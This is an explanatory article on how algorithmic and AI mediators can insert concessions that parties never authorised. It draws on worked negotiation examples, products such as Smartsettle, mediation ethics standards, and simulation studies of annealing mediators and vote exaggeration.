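# Unintended and emergent concessions in algorithmic negotiation and mediation

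## What does an algorithmic mediator do?

An algorithmic mediator is software that serves all the parties to a negotiation. It collects each party's preferences, usually in confidence, scores possible agreements by how well they fit those preferences, and proposes one for everybody to accept or refuse. Mediation is much older than this software, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *An Algorithm for Peace?* quotes United Nations guidance that describes a third party who assists others in a conflict "by helping them to develop mutually acceptable agreements". Mediation in this sense is voluntary, and any party can walk out.

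Software lets a mediator write more of the agreement. A program can propose terms on twenty issues at once, and to make the whole package acceptable, it may include a concession that a party never offered. The term "emergent concession" has no standard definition. Here it means a loss that results from the mediator's model, objective or search, and that the party had neither offered nor authorised before it appeared in a proposal.

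### A small trade

Thiessen and McMahon, in *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (2000), work through a dispute adapted from a Harvard teaching case. A state environment department has ordered a pulp mill, Riverside, to clean up its discharge into a river. The mill must install a scrubber, may have to close while it does so, and may receive money for complying. The full case has seven issues, but this section needs only two, the length of the closure and the size of the payment.

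Each of these matters is an *issue*, and each way of settling it is an *option*. Suppose the mill can close for zero, two or four months, and the payment can be $100,000, $125,000 or $150,000. A *package* fixes one option on every issue, so there are nine packages. The points in the table are made up for illustration. The department cares mostly about closure (70 points for four months, and 30 for the lowest payment). The mill cares mostly about money (80 points for the highest payment, and 20 for staying open) because, as in the original case, it has privately worked out that it could use the downtime well. Each cell gives the department's total and then the mill's.

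| | $100,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 30 / 20 | 15 / 60 | 0 / 100 |
| Two months | 65 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 35 / 90 |
| Four months | 100 / 0 | 85 / 40 | 70 / 80 |

If the parties split the difference on both issues, they end up in the middle cell with 50 points each. If the mill closes for the full four months and receives the full $150,000, the department gets 70 points and the mill gets 80. Both are better off because each conceded on the issue it cared less about. Negotiators call this *logrolling*.

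A party's *concession* on an issue is the value it places on its preferred option minus the value it places on the option in the package. In the trade, the department concedes 30 points on money and the mill concedes 20 on closure. In the middle cell, each concedes 50 in total, so both give up more in the compromise that looks more moderate.

The package of four months and $150,000 is also *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no change to it can benefit one party without harming the other. Five of the nine packages are Pareto-efficient, but one of them gives the department 100 points and the mill nothing, so an efficient package isn't necessarily fair. The mill would reject that package because it falls below the mill's *reservation value*, the lowest value at which it prefers an agreement to no agreement. A party's reservation value depends on what it could do without a deal, which for the mill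 might mean fighting the order in court. If the reservation values are 40 for the department and 45 for the mill, only the middle package and the trade are acceptable to both parties.

When more than two parties negotiate, the least each will accept can change during the talks, because a new alliance can strengthen or weaken anyone's fallback. The Program on Negotiation's *What Is Multiparty Negotiation?* acknowledges that in large talks it may be impossible to calculate every participant's alternatives.

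### Why the issues go together

If the department and the mill settle closure first, on its own, every month the department gains is a month the mill loses, and neither has anything else to offer in return. They compromise on two months, then do the same with the money, and finish with 50 points each, having bargained sensibly at every step. Thiessen and McMahon call this piecemeal thinking and say it "inevitably leaves value on the table". "Inevitably" is too strong, because if both parties had weighted the two issues equally, the middle cell would have been as efficient as any other. But parties seldom give issues the same relative weights, and more issues leave more room for trading one against another.

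Issues can also depend on one another. In *BREXIT 2.0 Negotiation Simulation with Smartsettle Infinity*, Holt, Ross and colleagues (2017) point out that if the United Kingdom joined the customs union, the Irish border would stop being an issue. If the parties negotiated the two issues separately, they could easily agree to both a customs union and border controls. Their software therefore lets the parties set a shared constraint that rules out this combination.

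Settling all the issues together means choosing among many possible packages. Seven issues with five options each make 78,125 packages, and twenty yes-or-no questions make more than a million. People cannot look through that many, so software can help by searching them.

### One text for everybody

Human mediators had a method for handling packages before they had computers. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, described it in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) as the single negotiating text. The mediator listens to the parties, writes a complete draft and asks each of them what is wrong with it. The mediator then redrafts and asks for more criticism, until further changes no longer seem to help. The parties don't have to accept anything until the end, when they say yes or no to the whole text.

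In the mill case, the first draft might have a two-month closure and $125,000. The department complains mainly about the short closure, and the mill mainly about the money. The second draft has four months and $150,000. Neither party had to make an offer to get there. That is much of the attraction, because an offer is hard to take back and the other side may read it as weakness.

But the mill never offered four months either. The mediator added them after inferring from the mill's relative silence that it would not much mind. In the original case, Riverside bluffs about how heavy a burden closure would be, and a mediator who believed the bluff would have written a different second draft. So the human procedure already produces terms that come only from the mediator's reading of a party. It also includes a check, because the mill reads each draft and can object in the next round.

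Thiessen and McMahon replace the draft with a "single negotiating form", an outline of the agreement with blanks for whatever is unresolved. They remark that each party can happily agree to the form, thinking the blanks will contain what it wants. The parties build the form together with a facilitator and set a bargaining range for each blank. Each party then privately tells the program how satisfied it would be with various outcomes. The parties agree on a tentative deal, which they expect to be inefficient. The program, an optimiser, then does the redrafting, using the tentative deal as a reference point to generate a better package.

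INFORMS (2008), the American society for operations research, published an even simpler version for two sides. Each side submits a list of issues, and the computer shows both sides the combined list. Each then enters a value function (a rule that gives every possible deal a number) and the minimum value it requires. From these the computer derives the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient deals. Each side may pad its list with issues it does not care about, since the other could exploit knowledge of what matters to it.

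### Agent, adviser, mediator

Negotiation software can work for different people, so it helps to ask whose preferences each system takes as input and who receives its output.

An *agent* bargains for one party, making and answering offers within limits that the party has set. An *adviser* also works for one party, but it only analyses or drafts, and a person does the bargaining. A *mediator* collects preferences from all parties and proposes the same package to each of them. You will treat a harmful term from the other side's agent as a demand, but you have reason to read the same term differently when a mediator proposes it, because you have confided in the mediator and its proposal suggests that the package as a whole is good for you. Most of the trouble with unchosen terms arises with mediators.

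Some products combine the roles of mediator and negotiating agent. *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (Thiessen and Holt, 2017) describes a claimant who negotiates with an insurer through a neutral server, on a platform the insurer supplies. The insurer's moves "may be totally automated if desired", and the icon that shows the insurer as online may represent a robot. In that case, the claimant deals with both a mediator and an automated agent that appears under the insurer's name.

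### Where people use such software

Algorithmic mediators are most common in online dispute resolution. At a Harvard Belfer Center seminar, the mediator Jeffrey Seul recalled that eBay used simple algorithms early on to mediate disputes between buyers and sellers.

Smartsettle, from the Canadian company iCan Systems, comes closer to the subject. Thiessen is the company's president, and it sells two products. Smartsettle ONE handles two parties and one sum of money. Each party makes visible bids and also secret ones, and if the secret bids overlap there is a deal. In Thiessen and Holt's worked example the claimant's last secret bid falls from $55,000 to $48,000, while the insurer's rises from $40,000 to $54,000. Any figure from $48,000 to $54,000 would suit both. The program weights each final bid by the size of its bidder's last move, 7 for the claimant and 14 for the insurer (in thousands):

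(7 × 48,000 + 14 × 54,000) ÷ 21 = 52,000

The result is closer to the bid of the party that moved further at the end, which rewards the claimant for having been reasonable early. Neither party entered $52,000, but both had authorised it because it lies inside the range that each had secretly accepted. The claimant therefore can't complain of a term they didn't choose.

People have settled at least one real case this way. In February 2019 a dispute in England over about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course had been in the court process for three months, and a telephone mediation had failed. The parties then settled within an hour of first using the tool. The Law Gazette reported a claim by Graham Ross, the mediator who introduced the tool, that this was the first online dispute in a public court in England and Wales to be resolved by an algorithm. There is no particular reason to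 doubt him on the facts, but he is not a disinterested source, as he also co-wrote the Brexit simulation and recommends the product to fellow mediators in infolaw's *Smart settlement*.

Smartsettle Infinity is designed for many parties and many issues, so it is the Smartsettle product that could produce an emergent concession. There is much less public evidence of its use. *Settlement of legal dispute using B.C.-produced robot mediator called first ever*, a Law360 article, reports a company officer's claim that First Nations groups had used it to set salaries and performance criteria for staff. The fullest published account of Infinity describes a Brexit simulation demonstrated at a conference in Liverpool. The three parties were the United Kingdom, the EU member states and the European Parliament. The Smartsettle team deduced their preferences from public information, the audience played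 the member states, and robots played the other two parties. The parties first reached an agreement worth 196 points to the member states. The program then found one worth 212 points to them that, by the vendor's account, was also better for the other two. The simulation is a fair illustration of the method, but no government had supplied the preferences and no participant stood to lose from a bad term.

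Other algorithmic mediators exist only in research. Some search for a package by simulated annealing, a method of trying random changes to a draft. More recent ones draft proposals with language models. Seul mentioned a study that found AI-written proposals clearer and less polarising than those of human mediators. When he mediates, he uses language models as advisers, to look for blind spots and options.

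Most recorded uses in international peacemaking have been trials. Seul recalled an experimental negotiation platform from the Sri Lankan peace process. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, in an undated commentary whose latest dated example is from 2020, described every AI tool it covered as a pilot or a proof of concept. Most of those tools gathered public views, for instance by analysing radio broadcasts in Uganda, and did not propose terms.

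The peace-agreement simulator built by the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, does work with the terms of an agreement. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, its makers extracted 20 possible provisions from peace proposals for Ukraine published since January 2024. The provisions listed in the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* range from Ukraine renouncing NATO membership to the use of frozen Russian assets for rebuilding. Each provision has two scores from 0 to 10 for each of four stakeholders (Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe): how far it satisfies the stakeholder, and how willing the stakeholder would be to compromise on it. The user drags provisions into a draft and sees whether any stakeholder's satisfaction falls below a minimum level. An "optimize" button then highlights the provisions most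 worth reconsidering. CSIS says the user assembles the draft, although the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying *The Economist*, wrote that the model generates it.

This is a working tool for analysts, not a mediator. The scores come from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the talks, and neither Kyiv nor Moscow entered any preferences. A high score for Ukraine's willingness to compromise is therefore an expert's guess that Ukraine would give way. A diplomat who took the optimised draft into a real negotiation would be presenting concessions that Ukraine had never offered.

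An AI that drafts an agreement for one side is acting as an adviser rather than a mediator. On 27 November 2026 the Russian state agency TASS reported, in *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a speech by Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation. Dmitriev said that one can ask an AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance". A term unfavourable to Kyiv would be in such a draft because Moscow had asked for a draft in its own favour.

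It is unclear whether anyone in Moscow works this way. The Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, in *Спецпосланник Путина раскрыл, как использует ИИ для соглашений и переговоров*, reported that Dmitriev uses AI to draft agreements, but the words it quotes do not go that far. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* notes that Dmitriev did not specify whether he had used neural networks to prepare negotiations. He did add that one has to verify the results every time. That advice also applies to the side doing the drafting, since a model's text may concede something that side never meant to offer.

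## What separates an intended concession from an emergent one?

With no standard definition of an emergent concession to borrow, it makes sense to build one up from the concession itself. Let v_ik(a) stand for the value that party i places on option a of issue k. If a* is the option the party likes best and x is the option in the package, the party's concession on that issue is

c_ik = v_ik(a*) − v_ik(x)

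In the pulp-mill trade, the mill's concession is therefore 20 on closure and nothing on money, because $150,000 is its preferred sum.

The formula needs only preferences, so it can be used even when a party confides in a mediator and never makes an offer. The everyday sense of a concession, a step down from an earlier offer, doesn't help much in that case. However, the formula assumes that each issue has its own value. If closure hurts the mill more when the payment is low, closure has no single value, and one can only compare the whole package with the mill's favourite package.

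The value a party places on each issue can also change during mediation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a quarrel between roommates by talking for eight to ten minutes with either a language-model mediator or a professional human one. They rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the talk. On average, the ratings rose by 0.20 with the software and fell by 0.36 with the humans. The groups had only 20 and 18 students, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but they do show a weakness in the definition, under which losing quiet hours counts as a smaller concession for a roommate who has just come to care less about them.

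### Origin and understanding

The formula measures only the size of a concession. To tell whether a concession was intended or emergent, we also need to know where the term came from and whether the party accepted it knowing what it was and roughly how much they would give up.

A concession is emergent only if the mediator computed the term, rather than a party proposing it, and the party that loses by it had not authorised it in advance. Emergence depends on the term's origin, so later consent doesn't change it. A concession is intended if the party knowingly made or authorised it, and unintended if the party would have refused had it understood the term and its cost. A concession can therefore be both emergent and intended, as when a party knowingly accepts a term that the mediator computed without its prior authority.

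The table runs through the combinations for a single term, the four-month closure.

| | The mill understands the term and its cost | The mill does not |
|---|---|---|
| A party proposed it, or the mill authorised it | The mill offers four months because it can use the downtime | The mill types "4", thinking that the form asks for weeks |
| The mediator computed it | The mill finds four months in a draft, asks its plant manager and agrees | The mill agrees because the program shows a high score, which rests on a wrong estimate of its priorities |

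The mediator wrote the clause, but that doesn't make the mill's consent incomplete when the plant manager approves the draft. Tenants also sign leases they didn't help draft, and some read every line first. The concession is emergent because it came from the mediator, and it is also intended because the mill knowingly agreed to it.

Suppose the program wrongly estimates that the mill gives 20 points to staying open and 80 to money, when it really gives them 60 and 40. The program displays a score of 80 for a four-month closure and $150,000, and the mill accepts. By the mill's own values, the package is worth 40. Splitting the difference on both issues would have given it 50, and the mill needed at least 45 to prefer a deal to no deal. The mill accepted a package it had reason to refuse, so its concession on closure is unintended.

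A concession can also fall between intended and unintended, as when a party unknowingly concedes by signing without reading a term that it would have accepted anyway. This does the party no harm, but an observer who sees only the signature can't tell it from a harmful case, in which the party would have rejected the term.

A party can fully understand a concession without making it freely. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators. One of them, a divorce mediator they call Ana, described clients who had suffered domestic violence and knowingly gave up things a court might have awarded them, because they wanted to leave the marriage quickly. Ana respects these large, fully understood concessions as the clients' own strategy. A stricter reader could object that the abuse pressured the clients into conceding. The Association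 of Family and Conciliation Courts, in its *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), calls domestic abuse a significant barrier to voluntary decision-making and requires mediators to screen for it.

Advance authority is clear in Smartsettle ONE, where a secret bid authorises a range of sums, but it can be much vaguer for a package. The mill might instruct the program to accept any package worth at least 45 points. Four months' closure at $150,000 would qualify, but the mill has authorised only a total score, not a four-month closure. It seems better to count a concession as authorised only if the party accepted that option, or a range containing it, on that issue. The kind of range also matters, because the bargaining ranges in Thiessen and McMahon's method set what the parties will discuss without committing anyone to the far end.

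People sometimes disguise a term's origin so that an intended term looks emergent. Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, describes a technique that mediators learn in training. A party that has an idea for a settlement but fears looking weak asks the mediator to present the idea as the mediator's own. The other side may also like the idea better that way, since people tend to value a suggestion less when it comes from an opponent.

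### The designer's intention

Whether a concession is intended or emergent depends here on what the party intended, whereas programmers often call a behaviour emergent when nobody designed it. An optimiser that trades four months of closure for $150,000 is doing exactly what its designer built it to do, even if the result surprises the mill. A programming error might instead make the search skip every two-month option, so that the program proposes four months by accident. If the mill reads that proposal and likes it, the mill intends a concession that the designer did not. Fixing bugs will therefore not eliminate emergent concessions, and an unintended concession does not prove that the software malfunctioned.

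Designers and their customers may also want things that the parties do not. According to *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution, or settlement outside court), mediation could become one-size-fits-all, with values that come from the technology field. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect any AI agent in a mediation to face a "prioritization challenge". Somebody has to decide whether the mediators, the parties, the host institution or the paying client come first, and at least one of them will lose by any decision. For example, a court might buy an AI mediator to clear its backlog, and the designer might tune it to produce as many agreements as possible. A litigant might then make a concession that the litigant did not intend but that everyone who built or bought the system welcomes.

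### May a mediator invent terms?

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) makes inventing options one of the main steps of its method. It advises negotiators to look past positions (what people demand) to interests (why they demand it), and then to devise options that no one had proposed. In the usual teaching example, which one of the mediators in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviews retells, two people want the same orange, one for the pulp and the other for the rind. If they cut it in half, each loses half of what they wanted. A mediator who asks why they want it can give each of them everything they wanted. Neither had proposed that division, and by the formula neither concedes anything, so an option that the mediator invents need not contain a concession.

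In most disputes, unlike the one over the orange, the invented option requires somebody to give something up. Howard Raiffa addressed such disputes in his 1980s work on "post-settlement settlements." After the parties reach a deal, a third party studies their confidential preferences and suggests another that should be better for both. If either refuses, the original deal stands. Suppose the department and the mill have settled on two months and $125,000, worth 50 points to each, and the third party suggests four months and $150,000. On the points in the original example, the mill's concession on closure doubles from 10 to 20, but its concession on money falls from 40 to nothing, so it ends up with 80. A ban on emergent concessions would rule out that improvement. The mill can protect itself by refusing a bad suggestion, provided that it knows its own values well enough to recognize one.

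Practising mediators defend their own proposals on similar grounds. The American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* holds that missing the exact midpoint does not make a proposal less neutral, as long as the mediator presents it as a realistic resolution that each side may accept for its own reasons. Waldman sees her job as helping both sides reach an outcome better than leaving the decision to a judge or jury. A mediator with that aim will sometimes have to think of things the parties haven't.

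The case against starts from self-determination, the norm that the parties decide. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution define it in their *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) as deciding without compulsion, with each party making "free and informed choices" about the procedure and the result. The word "informed" was new. The 1994 version, which Meyerson compares with this one, required only a voluntary, uncoerced agreement. The standards forbid mediators to undermine self-determination to gain higher settlement rates or fees, but acknowledge that no mediator can personally ensure that a choice was free and informed. They have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

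Such rules restrict pushing terms more than inventing them. In South Carolina, the Judicial Branch's *Standards of Conduct for Mediators* allow the mediator to raise issues and help the parties explore options. The 2025 family standards leave more of this work to the parties by requiring the mediator to encourage them to generate options themselves. Yet the same standards require the mediator to tell the parties that they may refuse any proposal, including one "by the mediator", so the drafters evidently expected some proposals to come from mediators. The 2025 text also has separate standards for self-determination and informed decision-making, which the 2005 text had combined in one definition. The split is sensible because a party can be free to refuse a term without understanding what it means.

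In 1996, Leonard Riskin distinguished two types of mediator. A *facilitative* mediator assumes that the parties can find a better solution than the mediator could, and mostly asks questions. An *evaluative* mediator assumes that they want guidance, and will assess their cases and propose terms. Both types still appear in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviews. Business and small-claims mediators were more directive, and some made recommendations, while divorce and workplace mediators held back. One divorce mediator regarded pushing an agreement as overstepping. Another mediator recalled a husband who "wanted the wife on the street", and pressed him until the couple reached what the mediator considered a fair agreement. The pressure seems justified, but it makes it hard to say that the concession originated with the husband.

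Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger take the most demanding position in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994), which puts the parties' empowerment (a recovered sense of agency) and their recognition of each other's point of view ahead of settlement. On this view, a mediator who writes an excellent package that everybody understands and accepts may still have wasted the mediation, because the parties didn't work it out themselves.

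The crux seems to be whether a term's origin matters in itself. Bush and Folger think it does, while Fisher, Ury and Raiffa think it hardly matters as long as the party understands the term and can refuse it. A company that wants its discharge permit settled can reasonably side with Fisher, Ury and Raiffa. Parents who will have to deal with each other for fifteen more years have better reason to side with Bush and Folger, because they will face their next disagreement without a mediator.

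Freedom to refuse is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a proposal can shift what the parties regard as reasonable even if no one accepts it. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure that became an anchor and stalled the negotiation.

Parties also give particular weight to a neutral's proposal. The American Bar Association, in *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), reasons that parties discount an opponent's exaggerations but take a mediator's statements at face value. It therefore tells lawyers who mediate not to say that a settlement is in a party's best interest, though they may give truthful information that makes this obvious. Waldman doubts that much of a boundary remains between the two, and the history supports her. In 1999 North Carolina's courts said that a mediator should never express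 an opinion for or against a proposal, but the state's current standards permit one as a last resort if a party asks. A program that shows the mill "80 points, up from 50" would be a borderline case, because the mill could hardly take this to mean anything except that the settlement is in its best interest, even though those words don't appear.

### Does software change the question?

In one sense, nothing separates them. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, argues that much human mediation is already partly algorithmic, because mediators reason step by step from the causes of a conflict to a solution. He also argues that when mediators use software, people and machines share agency. A human mediator may choose the objective, let a program search for a solution and then edit the result. The mill can still ask where the four months came from and what they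 will cost, but the answer to the first question now involves several contributors.

Scale and speed mostly affect understanding. A party that spends five minutes on each of twenty terms needs an hour and forty minutes to review a draft, while a program can have another ready in seconds. Automation could increase or reduce visibility. A program can record every concession and its source in a concession ledger, which a human mediator working from intuition cannot easily do. But a party that sees only a finished package and a score cannot object between drafts, as it could under Raiffa's single-text procedure.

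Professional guidance has so far concentrated on consent to the tool. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* advise mediators to disclose the technology, obtain everyone's informed consent and let uncomfortable parties opt out. In Britain the Family Mediation Council, in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), likewise asks for client consent, and insists that the mediator's own judgement is always required. A model disclosure in the Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) has the mediator promise to assess the output independently. These are reasonable rules, but a party who agrees to the use of an optimiser has not yet agreed to close its mill for four months. (Whether a court would hold it to the signed package is a separate matter.)

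The guidance also covers the field unevenly. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) exclude AI that runs on fixed rules or algorithms and creates no new content. According to Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026), the guidelines contemplate the drafting of settlements. They would therefore apply to a language model that words a clause, but apparently not to a classical optimiser that determines what the clause should require. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, which presents a vendor's coaching tools, is stricter. It says AI is compatible with self-determination when it helps people to prepare and understand, rather than recommending specific terms. Both an algorithmic mediator like Smartsettle Infinity and many human mediators would fail that test.

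Software may tell parties things that a mediator feels unable to say. A divorce mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues call Sophie says that some of her clients overestimate how well they would do outside mediation, but she feels that her role forbids her to tell them so. She would like a program to give them the odds instead: "AI can do that. I can't do that." If the program may also recommend a package, the parties can get a firm recommendation even while the mediator follows every rule about holding back.

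## How does an optimising mediator arrive at a package?

Optimising mediators mostly go through the same steps. The program asks the parties, such as the mill and the department, what they value (*preference elicitation*). It uses their answers to build a model that estimates how much any package is worth to each party. The parties or the designer decide which packages to allow, and the designer also chooses an *objective*, the quantity that the program tries to maximise. The program then searches the allowed packages for one that scores high on the objective and proposes it. The parties accept it, refuse it or send it back for revision.

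The mill case needs hardly any search. If the objective is the sum of the two parties' points, the program adds the two numbers in each of the nine cells. The highest total is 150, for a four-month closure and $150,000, and no other cell exceeds 125. The program scores every combination of options, so it can find this package without anyone proposing it.

With fifty yes-or-no clauses there are about 10^15 possible packages, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 35 years to get through them. Settling the clauses one at a time would be much faster, but the parties could no longer trade a concession on one clause for a gain on another. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) compares three procedures for two self-interested programs: bundling all the issues, settling them in parallel, and settling them in sequence. Bundling was the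 best procedure for each party and the only one that always gave an efficient result, though it can take more computation. Because the programs bargain directly, the result supports negotiating over packages but does not show whether a mediator would help.

The questions a program asks limit what its model can contain. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had participants in a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller divide 100 points among four issues. When the participants restated their preferences afterwards, the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.58 on average), so even numbers that people enter themselves may go out of date within one conversation. A program can also ask what a whole package is worth to a party (a *value query*), or only which of two packages the party prefers (a *comparison query*), or it can infer the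 numbers from what the parties say. The software that Bergen and Kraus tested estimated the students' preferences with a root-mean-square error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the professional mediators, though it then wrote a report for a human mediator instead of proposing a package.

### A hundred clauses and a random draft

In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) automated Raiffa's single negotiating text procedure for contracts whose clauses depend on one another. In their experiment, a mediator program drafts contracts and two software agents vote on them.

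A contract has 100 clauses, each either in (1) or out (0), which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different contracts. Each agent has its own 100 × 100 matrix H of random numbers between −1 and +1. The cell H_ij is what the agent gains or loses when clauses i and j are both in the contract, and the diagonal cell H_ii is what clause i is worth by itself. The agent's value for a contract S is the sum of the cells for all the pairs present:

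U = Σ_i Σ_j H_ij S_i S_j

Suppose clause 1 closes the mill, clause 2 pays it, and the mill's cells are H₁₁ = −0.6, H₂₂ = 0.5, H₁₂ = 0.4 and H₂₁ = 0.3. The closure alone is worth −0.6 and the payment alone 0.5, but together they are worth 0.6. The mill would refuse the closure on its own but welcome it once the contract includes the payment. Adding a clause to a contract that already has fifty brings in the clause's own cell and a hundred interaction cells, so its value depends almost entirely on what else the contract contains.

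The mediator begins with a random contract. If each clause has an even chance of being included, the draft contains about fifty clauses that nobody proposed before either agent has voted. The mediator then picks a clause at random, adds it if it is missing or removes it if it is present, and both agents vote on the result. If both accept, the mediator makes its next random change to the new contract. If either rejects it, the mediator returns to the last contract that both accepted and makes another random change there. The process ends after a fixed number of proposals, which was 2,500 in the runs described in a companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003).

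The mediator therefore makes every addition. The companion article acknowledges that the random changes take no account of which contracts are preferable "or even sensible", so a clause on maintaining the scrubber could appear in a contract that doesn't include a scrubber.

The votes filter removals as strictly as additions. Suppose a clause hurts the mill and benefits the department when the rest of the contract is held fixed. The mill can keep the clause out by voting against it if the first draft omits it, but the department can keep it in by voting against its removal if the first draft includes it. Whether the mill makes that concession may therefore depend on a random choice in the first draft.

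### Hill-climbers and annealers

How much of the random draft remains in the final agreement depends on how the agents vote. A *hill-climber* accepts a contract only if it is better for that agent than the last one both accepted. It therefore rejects any change that leaves it worse off at first, even if that change could lead to a much better contract. In the run that Klein and colleagues present as typical of two hill-climbers, the mediator found only two contracts that were improvements for both (the companion article reports a handful). Each accepted contract changes one clause, so nearly all the clauses in the final agreement were unchanged from the random draft.

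An *annealer* sometimes accepts a contract that is worse for it, which lets it cross a valley on the way to a better contract. It accepts with probability

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T))

where ΔU is the value that the agent would lose and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. A contract that improves the agent's position makes ΔU negative, and the agent always accepts it. Faced with a loss of 2, the agent accepts 82% of the time at a temperature of 10, 37% of the time at 2, and almost never at 0.2, by which point it has become a hill-climber. (*Negotiating Complex Contracts* prints "max" instead of "min", which would make an annealer accept everything. The companion article has the standard rule.)

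The table gives the results for each pairing. The first number in each cell is the agents' combined value, or *welfare*, as a share of the best attainable. The numbers in brackets show how close the contract came to each agent's own optimum, with agent 1 first.

| | Agent 2 hill-climbs | Agent 2 anneals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hill-climbs | 0.86 (0.73 / 0.74) | 0.86 (0.99 / 0.51) |
| Agent 1 anneals | 0.86 (0.51 / 0.99) | 0.98 (0.84 / 0.84) |

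Two annealers get 0.84 each, while two hill-climbers get about 0.73 each. But when an annealer meets a hill-climber, the annealer gets 0.51 and the hill-climber 0.99. At a high temperature the annealer accepts almost anything, so the contract drifts towards the ideal of the hill-climber, which accepts only changes that benefit it. Klein and colleagues call the annealer's loss the "conceder's penalty". The choice of strategy is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by hill-climbing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both hill-climb than if both anneal.

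The annealer voted for the contracts that left it badly off, so a log of the votes would record the concessions as its own. The company behind the annealer might disagree, because it had set only a temperature, a general willingness to concede, and had never looked at a particular clause.

To protect the annealer, the researchers first had it monitor the other agent and switch to hill-climbing if that agent was a hill-climber. This helped somewhat. Against a hill-climber, an ordinary annealer scored 180 points to its opponent's 700, while the adaptive annealer scored 340 to 500. But recognising a hill-climber took several hundred proposals, and the first hundred had already determined 40 to 60% of the final welfare. The researchers also tried starting the annealer at a low temperature, which removed the penalty for annealing but also most of the benefit.

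A mediator doesn't automatically improve on direct bargaining. In the companion article, two programs that traded offers over interdependent clauses without a mediator averaged 94% of the optimum, against 86% for two hill-climbers with one. The comparison is rough because the bargaining example has 40 clauses and the mediated experiment has 100. Still, the mediator's value evidently comes from getting a party to accept temporary losses.

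### A mediator that can overrule the parties

Klein and colleagues then moved the annealing from the agents to the mediator. The agents can remain hill-climbers, voting only for contracts that suit them. The mediator may adopt a contract that one or both agents have rejected and build on it, but it becomes less likely to do so over time.

Yes-or-no votes gave the mediator too little information, and welfare stayed well below what two annealers had achieved. So the researchers had the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts 1, a weak accept 0, a weak reject −1 and a strong reject −2. The mediator adds the two votes and adopts the contract if the total is zero or more. Otherwise, it applies the annealing rule.

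Suppose the mediator adds a four-month closure to the mill's contract. The department votes strong accept and the mill weak reject. The votes total 1 − 1 = 0, so the mediator keeps the closure despite the mill's objection. Had the mill rejected it strongly, the total would have been −1 and the mediator would normally have dropped the closure, though early in the negotiation it might have kept it. If the rule works directly on the total, at a temperature of 1 the mediator keeps 37% of the contracts that score −1 and about 2% of those that both agents strongly reject.

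The mill's concession is emergent, because the mediator added the closure and the mill voted against it. It is also what the designers wanted, since logrolling depends on clauses that hurt one agent a little and help the other a lot. By letting such clauses through, the mediator reaches about 99% of the best attainable welfare. Later changes may compensate the mill or remove the closure, but the protocol guarantees neither.

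An agent can exploit this by marking all its votes as strong. Its strong accepts then override the other side's weak rejections, and its strong rejections block the other side's strong accepts (1 − 2 = −1). Klein and colleagues use the term "mixed win" for a contract the mediator adopts when one agent supports it and the other opposes it, and an exaggerator gets far more of these. Capping the number of strong votes didn't help, because a low cap deprived the mediator of information and a high cap let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end.

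A parity rule did work. The mediator keeps a running count of mixed wins and never lets either agent get more than three ahead. The table shows how close the agents came to their own optima with and without the rule.

| | Both truthful | One exaggerates (exaggerator / truthful agent) | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity rule | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Lead of at most three | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.79 |

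In simulations covering several patterns of exaggeration, the rule left an agent better off being honest than exaggerating, whatever the other agent did. The researchers left a formal proof to future work. They compare mixed wins to tokens that both agents must spend at about the same rate. A truthful agent spends nearly all of its tokens on clauses that bring it a large gain, while an exaggerator spends some on clauses that matter little to it. The rule equalises the number of overrides, but not the harm they do. If the department loses on three minor clauses and the mill loses on a closure, a paperwork rule and a reporting deadline, each has been overridden three times.

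Klein and colleagues point out that a mediator with the power to ignore votes could use it to favour one side, so they designed a version without a mediator. The agents take turns proposing a single change. If the other agent rejects it, a dice roll that both can see determines whether it goes through anyway. Each agent starts with two tokens and gives one to the other whenever its change overrides the other's vote. This version also reached 99% of the optimum, in about 200 exchanges. Every change now comes from an agent that presumably wants it, but the first draft is still random, so the final package can contain clauses that neither agent proposed.

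### How the process ends

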